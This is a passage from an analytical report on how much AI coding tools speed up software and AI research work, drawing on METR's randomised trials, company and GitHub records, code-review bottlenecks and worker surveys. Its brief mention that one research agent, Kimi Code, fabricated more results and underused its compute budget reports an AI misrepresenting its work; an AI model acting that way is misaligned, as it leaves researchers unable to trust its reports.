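The list also changes once some tasks take little effort. METR's trial with open-source programmers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), included screen recordings of 74 tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time coding and looking for information. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for the AI and reviewed its output, and they were idle somewhat more often. A task list from before AI would omit most of these activities.

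*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a ten-day project in which AI agents wrote all the exam questions under study. Of roughly 80 hours of human work, 52.5% was spent building and operating the pipeline, 15% designing the evaluation and its statistics, and 10% framing the research. This was one small project, far from frontier AI development, but it shows how completely delegation can change how people spend their remaining hours.

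METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) points out that people use AI on the tasks where they expect it to help, so time savings measured only on those tasks overstate the gain across the whole day.

When AI agents do every step, they can spend most of the time waiting. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), agents tried to improve models by training them. Waiting for training runs, together with submitting and grading the results, took 35–95% of the elapsed time, and 76–91% in six runs on competition mathematics. These shares depend on how much training the benchmark requires, so they don't apply directly to a company.

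*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that three research agents also spent most of their time on experiments. Kimi Code was the fastest, taking 4.1 hours in total against 13 for Claude Code, but its shorter time was a sign of worse research, since it fabricated more and didn't use its full compute budget for experiments.

### From a working week to a range

Owen's interviewees gave only rough estimates of how they spend their time, and Chan and colleagues still list time-tracking software for researchers as something to build. The forty-hour week below is therefore invented, with long hours for coding and debugging because the interviewees described these as time-consuming. The last two columns show how many hours of work a researcher could hand to AI and still save time after briefing it and checking its output. The delegable share is these hours as a fraction of the week.

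| Activity | Hours | Delegable, cautious | Delegable, generous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing questions and next steps | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Designing experiments | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Writing code | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Running and monitoring | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Debugging | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Analysing results | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Reading, writing and meetings | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 8 | 26 |

The delegable share is 20% in the cautious case and 65% in the generous one. If AI makes the delegated work four times faster, Amdahl's law gives labour multipliers of 1.18 and 1.95. The corresponding progress multipliers are 1.05 and 1.24, assuming a labour weight of 0.4, an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, and the λ of 0.8 from the earlier example.

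A researcher who delegates all coding but otherwise matches the cautious column would delegate 13 hours of work, or about a third of the week, giving a progress multiplier of about 1.09. Debugging accounts for 6 hours of the 18-hour difference between the cautious and generous columns, more than any other activity, so GPT-6's failures on hard debugging tasks are a reason to doubt the generous total.

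The invented hours for coding may be too high. Coding and debugging take 45% of the invented week, but DX's newsletter article *The gap between developers' ideal and actual workdays* reports that software developers in general spend 11% of their week coding and 9% debugging. If AI researchers' weeks were similar, delegating all coding and debugging would cover only 20% of their time, the same as the cautious total.

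## Randomised trials of AI help with programming

The fourfold speedup on delegated work in the invented working week was an assumption. Researchers can measure such a speedup in a randomised trial, where chance decides which people use AI, or which tasks they use it for. Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when people choose where to use AI.

### The first trials

The first trials found gains, some of them large. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reviews the best-known ones. Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript, and measured a 56% gain for those with an AI assistant. Cui and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 firm, and found that those with an assistant completed 26% more tasks. According to *One Developer Is All You Need*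 (2026), junior developers got most of that gain, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing measurable.

These percentages measure different things. Peng and colleagues timed one small, self-contained job, of a kind that probably appears many times in AI models' training data. The company experiments measured output partly by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before they go into the product. A developer can raise that count by splitting one change into two.

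Later reviews found the same problem across the field. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) collected 14 studies of programmers' productivity, ten of them randomised, and found that their designs differed substantially. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 markers of productivity in the literature and found that a typical study uses five.

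### METR's trial of early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR avoided the counting problem by settling the list of tasks before anyone knew which would get AI help. It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

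Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, split into tasks of at most two hours. For each task, they predicted how long it would take with AI and without. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. If so, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Afterwards they reported their working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for. METR used screen recordings to check that they followed the rules.

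The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). That is a task speedup of 0.84, where 1 means no effect.

The raw averages differed by even more, 34%, but the coin tosses had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. METR corrected for this with the predictions that developers had made before the toss. In simplified form, the regression is

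log(time taken) = a + b × log(predicted time without AI) + c × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not)

The effect of AI is then e^c − 1. A c of 0.174 gives 19% more time.

The developers had expected the opposite, predicting that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, who predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

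A 20% cut would be a task speedup of 1.25, so the developers' estimate was about one and a half times the measured figure. They generally judged their work reasonably well, as their predictions of how long a task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without, but they were wrong about how AI would affect their speed. Nate Rush, who worked on the trial, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial does not fully explain the gap. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which could make the time seem shorter, but METR considers the evidence that they traded speed for ease unclear.

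### Why the developers were slower

METR examined 21 possible explanations. It found some evidence for five of them, unclear evidence for ten, and evidence against six. The five likely ones are:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complicated, and developers reported that AI did worse in them.
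- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
- The AI lacked knowledge that experienced contributors have but never write down.

The screen recordings support the fourth explanation. Developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and 4% waiting for it. METR couldn't settle whether the slowdown came partly from this waiting, or from AI leading developers to do more than the task required. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per predicted hour of work when they could use AI, but those who reported that their tasks had grown slowed down less than the others.

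METR found little sign that a flaw in the trial produced the result. Developers broke the ban on AI in only 3 of 54 recordings, and those who used a similar editor in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI. However, METR warns against relying on any single explanation, because 16 developers are too few to compare subgroups reliably.

The programmer Simon Willison thinks the trial mainly captured a learning curve, since 56% of the participants had never used Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI. Rush replied that some earlier trials had found gains among people with no more experience with their tools than these participants had, and that over 90% of the participants had reasonable practice in prompting language models. He agreed that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, which the trial could not show.

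Rush also pointed out that long experience with AI may make people worse at programming without it. A trial would then find a larger speedup even if nobody had become any faster with AI. This matters for the progress multiplier because engineers at the comparison company, which has no AI, would still be used to programming without it.

Even with a flawless design, a trial of 16 people can't show what a different group would have done. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, the results of repeated trials could range from 55% less time to 193% more, even with no further progress in AI. The reanalysis estimates a 66–79% probability that the average effect is a slowdown. METR's narrower interval is therefore best read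 as a result about these developers and projects. Like the developers in METR's trial, staff at AI companies know their own code well, so the trial is more relevant to them than a test with a toy web server. However, the companies' models have improved a great deal since the trial.

### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 were new. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, and some of the new projects were smaller and younger than those in the first trial. The method was the same, except that METR now paid developers $50 an hour.

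| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Task speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. METR calls the result for the returning developers "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. The estimate for these developers moved from a slowdown in the first trial to a speedup in the second, though both confidence intervals in the second trial include zero. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, wrongly describes the estimate as essentially unchanged.

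METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. It bases this mainly on conversations with the participants, and regards the trial data as only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

### People who won't work without AI

The main problem was that many developers were unwilling to work without AI. A growing share did not want to do half of their work without it, so some of the keenest AI users never joined. Those who did join could choose which tasks to submit, and 30–50% of them said they held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The lower pay probably made such refusals more common.

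In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by 75% on the other four. All ten would take 20 hours without AI and 12.8 with it, a speedup of 1.56. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial records 12 hours without AI and 10.8 with it, a speedup of 1.11.

METR argues that the bias has limits, because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. In the example, though, the four missing tasks are also a minority but account for 6 of the 7.2 hours AI saves.

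Participants also skipped some of the tasks they had submitted. Some were less likely to finish a task if it had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If people abandoned the no-AI tasks that were going slowest, the remaining ones would make work without AI look faster than it was.

Developers who used several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long a task took. Suppose an agent takes an hour to finish a task, and the developer spends 15 minutes of that hour giving instructions and checking the work, and the other 45 on something else. The task took 15 minutes of the developer's time, but an hour passed before it was done. A company measuring its engineers' total output would want the first figure, while a colleague waiting for the code would want the second. METR could not reliably tell which figure developers had reported.

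Some developers also told METR that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, or that they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests. These differences could bias the result in either direction. Overall, METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers.

### Differences between tasks and developers

METR published the data, so others could look for signs of which kinds of developers and tasks were missing. If the developers who stayed away and the tasks developers held back were the ones where AI helps most, some of that pattern might also appear among the remaining tasks. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, first estimated the effect for all participants together and got a 6% speedup.

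The speedup was weakly related to how much time developers had predicted AI would save. It was 12% for tasks with a predicted saving of at least an hour and 5% for the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying others, partly because it made the difference larger. The speedup varied more between developers than between these two groups of tasks, and the developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%.

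TFD then tried to allow for the missing data by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, and that the missing ones resemble the upper end of those in the trial. This raises the overall speedup from 6% to about 20%. TFD deliberately picked assumptions that favour a large effect and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess.

The figure isn't an upper limit either. If many of the missing tasks were twenty-hour jobs that AI could do in two, the data would contain nothing like them. The reanalysis shows that correcting for selection could plausibly raise the estimate from a small gain to a moderate one, but it cannot rule out a large gain.

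### Trials that avoid the problem

METR has considered several other designs. It could pay more and run shorter trials, which might persuade developers to accept working without AI. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks. But even fewer developers would agree to take part in that second design, and its results would be less precise because developers differ so much from each other.

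METR has since tried a third option, in which everyone does the same task and nobody has to give up AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

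This task is much closer to AI research than most of the work in the earlier trials. But the 1.8 compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one speeds people up over working by hand. Fable 5's speedup would be 1.8 if Opus 4.6 gives no speedup, and 2.7 if Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times faster. The pilot also covers only one task, which has a clear numerical goal, and METR published it as an unpolished note that had gone through less review than its full studies.

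Such comparisons could still show how the task speedup changes from one model to the next. But to calculate the speedup over no AI from a chain of them, researchers would also need at least one reliable comparison with people working without AI, and fewer and fewer people want to work that way.

### From a task speedup to research

A trial that fixes each task in advance measures a task speedup, the first of the quantities that lead to the progress multiplier. It can't measure the value that people gain by changing what they work on. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026) distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, and shows that the three can differ substantially.

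Suppose a researcher's eight-hour day without AI consists of seven hours of difficult debugging, where AI doesn't help, and one hour of plotting results, which AI makes ten times faster. With AI, the same work takes 7.1 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.13. The researcher then switches to spending four hours debugging and four hours plotting with AI. The plotting would take 40 hours by hand, so the new day's work would take 44 hours without AI, and the uplift on new tasks is 5.5.

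If the researcher divides the day well, the uplift in value is at least 1.13, because the researcher could have kept the old mix of tasks and done more of it. It is at most 5.5, because producing everything in the new day by hand would take 44 hours. METR's trials should come closer to the lower figure if developers submit the tasks they would have done anyway. But some participants in the second trial said that outside it they now took on different kinds of work, to suit what AI does well.

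METR also left out the reviewers' own time, counting only the time that developers spent answering them. That omission could be important, since Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) found across 718 firms that AI agents lengthen code review, which limits the gain in finished software.

The largest extrapolation is from programming to research. The open-source developers fixed bugs and added features in short tasks, and did not have to choose research questions or wait days for a training run. A rough conversion applies each measured speedup to the 18 hours of coding and debugging in the invented 40-hour research week and leaves the other 22 hours unchanged. It keeps the earlier assumptions about compute (a labour weight of 0.4, an elasticity of 1 and a λ of 0.8).

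| Result | Task speedup | Labour multiplier | Progress multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trial | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Second trial, new developers | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Second trial, returning developers | 1.22 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Returning developers, top of the interval | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.06 |

Taken at face value, the trials imply that the AI tools of 2025 changed the pace of software progress by a few per cent at most. The fourfold speedup assumed earlier would require AI to cut the time for a task by 75%, but the largest reduction within METR's intervals is 38%. Selection could explain part of that difference, and newer models could explain more of it.

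But under the same assumptions, a better trial of programming could not raise the estimated progress multiplier above 1.21, its value if coding and debugging took no time at all. It could be higher only if AI helped with the other 22 hours of the week, or if researchers found better uses for the time they save.

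## Company and repository records: more code, more checking

A trial times people on tasks they listed in advance. Company records and code-hosting sites cover everything developers finished over months or years, including work they took on only because AI made it quicker. These records also show what happened to the code afterwards. However, the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so a change in their output may have other causes.

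### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the product) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

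In early 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after that person first used AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. By this estimate, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to 1.46 times the old level by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred across developers regardless of their own AI use. AI may have caused some of that too, for instance if better models reached everyone at once, but this method can't detect it.

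The 1.46 estimate is uncertain. Two stricter methods compare each new user only with developers who had not yet started. They give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. But the gain may partly appear to grow with use because developers who produce more code for any reason also accumulate more AI-written code.

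Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the official target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold and new features per developer rose 2.1-fold, but the records don't show whether the fixes repaired old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. They also don't show what the additional code was worth.

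He and his colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry, because the company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that was not statistically significant. The weaker result in older repositories fits the slowdown METR measured in large, mature projects.

### What happened to review

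The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the company turned to AI review tools.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | End of the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |
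| Merged | 91% | 85% |

About half of all pull requests received a human approval with no comment, both before and after. Reviewers handled most of their additional load by approving more changes without comment. The AI-written changes they did look at took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer.

The company did not get faster at careful review. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from 63 hours before the surge. For all merged changes, the same measure rose to about 66 hours and then fell in early 2026 because fewer changes went through careful review.

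The records show no collapse in code quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is weak evidence, though, because the share of reversals can fall simply as the volume of code grows, and neither measure captures service failures or code that becomes hard to change a year later.

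### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, and measured their output at several stages. Developers save their work in commits, small bundles of related changes, then combine commits into pull requests and eventually package a version of the program as a release.

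The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier, then compared how their output changed over the following months. It used controls from the previous year because controls from the same year might have been using AI without leaving any public trace. The table shows the gains 21–30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents supervised as they work | Agents working alone | Sum |
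| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,627% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not applicable | 30% |

The main result is that AI raised coding activity, measured in commits, by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Several features of the study's design affect how far to trust these numbers.

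- People often try a new tool at the start of a busy period. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised commits by 23%. Busy periods therefore probably explain only a small part of the AI effect.
- The sums combine different people. The autocomplete figures come from developers who subscribed in 2022, and the agent figures from those who adopted agents in 2025.
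- Each developer's percentage gain counts equally, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two has as much influence as someone who goes from 50 to 100. For the most active quarter of developers, who made 20 or more commits a week on average, the three gains add up to only 90%. Engineers at AI companies probably resemble this group more than they resemble occasional contributors.
- The rise in releases is uneven. People who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, released 29% more, but the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex are close to zero.

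Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the additional software. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before. Downloads of new apps on Google's Play Store and the Chrome Web Store did not rise either. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to find and try them. The lack of growth in use matters less for AI research, because a company doesn't need the public to download its experiment code. The equivalent of a popular app there would be a finding that improves the laboratory's next model.

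The two research teams explain the growth of the gain over time differently. He and colleagues link it to accumulated use, but they could not separate use from better models. In their test, a made-up model release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. The gain for these users held steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. This suggests that better models are the main cause. If so, measurements from 2025 will understate the current effect.

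### How much of the gain survives

To explain the losses between stages, Demirer and colleagues use a CES function at each one. It combines the output of the previous stage with the work needed to turn that output into something larger. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by A and nothing else changes, the output of the next stage rises by a factor of

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

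Fitting this to the autocomplete results gives θ = 0.75 and an elasticity σ of 0.25, so ρ is −3. With these values, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%, since 0.25^(−1/3) is 1.59. After five such stages, from lines of code to releases, the gain would be about 9%. Agents produce larger gains because they also help with commits and pull requests.

An elasticity of 0.25 means that extra code is a poor substitute for the work that follows it. If the same elasticity applied between coding and the rest of a researcher's work, it would weaken the objection that people can exceed the limit set by Amdahl's law by reallocating their time. With coding at 40% of the time and four times faster, the researcher's output would rise by a factor of 1.49 under Kwa's formula, close to the 1.43 under Amdahl's law. The elasticity estimate is rough, however, because it fits two parameters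 to five numbers and assumes that people never shift their effort to the later stages, though in practice they would.

The implied progress multiplier also depends on what is counted. The next table shows the multiplier each gain would imply if it applied to all research labour, under the same compute assumptions used to convert METR's trial results.

| What the record counts | Gain in output | Implied progress multiplier |
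| --- | --- | --- |
| Commits, Demirer and colleagues | 2.8 | 1.39 |
| Pull requests, raw rise, He and colleagues | 2.09 | 1.27 |
| Pull requests, main estimate, He and colleagues | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| Releases, Demirer and colleagues | 1.3 | 1.09 |

The lower rows are better guides because a release is closer to a finished product than a commit, and the 1.46 figure excludes the rise that all developers shared. Even these rows overstate AI's effect on research if AI helps less with the parts that produce no code.

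### Where the time goes

Someone has to brief the AI and then read what it writes. Screen recordings from METR's first trial showed developers spending time on prompts and clean-up. In a company, colleagues do much of the reading. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers with heavy review loads, found that the volume can cause fatigue and lead people to skim or skip reviews. Most respondents to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests, and described low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers as part of the pressure.

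A modest increase in code can cause long delays when changes queue for review. Suppose one reviewer can handle an average of ten changes a day, and an average of eight a day arrive at random times. In the simplest model of a queue, the average change spends 1/(10 − 8) of a day, or half a day, waiting and under review. If nine arrive a day, that doubles to a full day. At 9.5 it is two days, and above ten the backlog grows until someone skips reviews or stops submitting code.

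AI projects show signs of the same pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before coding agents, so AI can't explain the whole difference from other contributors.

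Debugging takes longer when nobody remembers how the code works. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), one employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The new code also has to fit with existing systems, which may help explain why the software company gained so little in its older repositories.

The evidence on later maintenance is mixed. He et al. cite studies in which AI-written code increased complexity and left more of the maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers found code that others had written with AI no harder to extend than code written without it. A company that counts merged changes would record the gain immediately but any extra maintenance work much later.

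### When handing over a task saves time

A simple rule shows how these costs reduce the task speedup. Suppose a task takes t minutes by hand. Briefing the AI takes b minutes and checking its work takes c. The AI succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the developer redoes the whole task by hand. The expected time is

b + c + (1 − p)t

For a one-hour task with 5 minutes of briefing and 15 of checking, a 70% success rate gives a total of 5 + 15 + 18 = 38 minutes, a task speedup of 1.58. At 30%, the total is 62 minutes, slightly longer than doing the task by hand. Handing over the task saves time only if the success rate p is above (b + c)/t, which here is 20/60, or 1/3. Even an AI that never failed would give a speedup of only 3, because briefing and checking would still take 20 minutes.

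The developer could also brief the AI again after a failure. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the expected time would be (b + c)/p, or 29 minutes at a 70% success rate and 67 minutes at 30%. The break-even success rate would still be one in three. But an AI that has failed a task once is probably more likely to fail it again, so real retries should help less.

Both formulas assume that checking finds every failure. Suppose instead that it finds a share d of them, and that each one it misses costs m minutes later, including the search for the bug and the repair. The expected time becomes

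b + c + (1 − p)(d × t + (1 − d) × m)

If checking finds 80% of failures and each missed failure adds four hours, the time at a 70% success rate rises from 38 minutes to 49. The break-even success rate rises from 33% to 58%. In AI research, a missed error can do more than use up working time. A bug in experiment code might waste a long training run, or make a good idea look bad so that the team abandons it.

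The formula also shows when a quick check is enough. Suppose a five-minute check finds half of the failures. If a missed failure wastes four hours, the total is 55 minutes with the quick check and 49 with careful checking. If it wastes only two hours, the quick check is better, at 37 minutes against 42. The software company's many approvals without comment could therefore be sensible for low-risk changes, but we can't tell from its records, which don't include the time later lost to errors.

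The person who saves time is often not the one who does the checking. Suppose a colleague does the checking, which takes 15 minutes longer than it would for a hand-written version. At a success rate of 30%, the author spends 5 minutes briefing the AI and an average of 42 minutes redoing the work, for a total of 47 minutes instead of the 60 it would take by hand. The author saves 13 minutes, but the two people together lose 2. A study that records only the author's time would count this as a speedup.

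### Can AI do the checking?

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review became "a new bottleneck". Claude now reviews every proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

The existing checks had missed these bugs, so catching a third of them is a real improvement. The result is less useful for judging whether AI could replace human reviewers. Anthropic doesn't report how many incidents it examined or how often the AI reviewer raised false alarms, each of which takes up someone's time. The AI reviewer may also do worse on AI-written code if it tends to miss the same kinds of bugs as the model that wrote the code.

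The delegation rule gives an idea of how good an automated reviewer would have to be. For the earlier one-hour task, with a 70% success rate and four hours lost to each missed failure, the total with careful human checking is 49 minutes. If AI did all the checking without taking any human time, it would need to find only 52% of failures to match that. If it found a third, the total would be 59 minutes, and almost all of the benefit of delegation would be gone. The reviewer Anthropic tested probably finds more than a third of all bugs, since the test used bugs that had already escaped notice. The required rate rises with the time lost to each missed failure, reaching 63% at six hours.

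In a February 2026 essay, the programmer Armin Ronacher describes two ways to handle large volumes of code. One is to limit what comes in, as the open-source project Pi does by automatically closing pull requests from people its maintainers don't know well enough to trust. The other is to have machines review the code first, so that people see only what passes. StrongDM's instructions to its coding agents go further and forbid human review altogether, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*.

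At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI review let many changes skip the queue for human review, and the available measures show no sudden harm. By the end of the study, about a third of the company's pull requests had no human review. Demirer and colleagues therefore already seem too strict when they assume in their model that AI output is worthless until a person has reviewed it, unless automation is complete. But human review also spreads knowledge of the code among the staff, which automated checks don't do, so some of the time saved on review may be lost to slower debugging.

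Faster review also leaves people with more decisions about what to do next. Anthropic reports that its employees now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue. In AI research, after a reviewer confirms that the code for an experiment is correct, someone still has to decide whether the experiment is worth the computing time.

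## Surveys: how much faster workers say they are

Company records show how much code and how many releases workers produced, but not how much the extra work was worth. Surveys at least let researchers ask the people who did it. They are also cheap to run and can cover models that nobody outside the company has used. But respondents have to compare what they did in a month with what they would have done without AI.

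### METR's survey of technical workers

METR's survey of 349 technical workers, run between February and April 2026, is one of the most detailed. The sample included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. On average, respondents had programmed for 12 years but had used AI agents for only seven months. METR found them through GitHub, university directories, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so those who did may have unusual views about AI.

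METR asked one question about speed and three about value, meaning whatever the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The value questions were roughly these:

- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many people with your skills and knowledge, but no AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

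The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median answer on speed was 3 times. Someone who answers "two months" to the first value question should answer "half" to the third, but the two sets of answers differed noticeably. METR also expected higher answers to the second question than to the first, because people working in parallel lose time to coordination, but the results didn't clearly show this. Respondents probably don't have a precise figure in mind.

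People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have lowered their answers because they knew that developers in METR's first trial had overestimated their speedup. They may also have lowered them too far, or AI may help less with their work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean that the other groups' answers are too high.

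METR examined the seven people who claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. It could see public results from two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. A third seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought this had raised the quantity of output more than its value.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of a large gain. METR used Claude's guesses for the salaries, and an employee's willingness to pay may be a poor measure of AI's value at work, since most of that value goes to the employer.

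### Speed, output and value

An example from METR's note on task substitution shows why one person can give several correct answers. An engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, which take an hour each, and half on pull requests, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a pull request to one hour and doesn't help with documents. The engineer still divides the day in half, so daily output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests to 4 of each. METR assumes that the day's value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so each is worth more when there is more of the other.

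| Question | Calculation | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much faster can you do your old work? | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.67 |
| How much more value do you produce? | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 |
| How much longer would today's work take without AI? | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3 |
| How many more pull requests do you finish? | 4 / 0.8 | 5 |

The gap between the second and third answers grows when people take on work they would never have done by hand, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible case. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Suppose the engineer spent one month on this and eleven months on other work that AI didn't speed up. By hand, the year's work would have taken 11 + 48 = 59 months instead of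 12, a speedup of 4.9. But the company had put off such repairs for years, so the fixes were probably worth much less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out this analysis mathematically. The philosopher Toby Ord criticised its assumptions about value. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on AI and the economy, Cunningham and Whitfill accept that the assumptions are simplified but maintain that the main conclusion holds under broader ones. The ranking of the measures also holds only if people know where AI helps them.

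For the progress multiplier, value is the best of these measures, because a laboratory gains nothing from finishing work it didn't need.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its staff in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were its most capable models. Respondents reported an average productivity gain of about 50%, and said 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. The questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, had separate questions about time spent and volume of output. Its overall productivity question offered bands, such as getting 20–40% more done in the same time, and didn't cover how much the additional work was worth.

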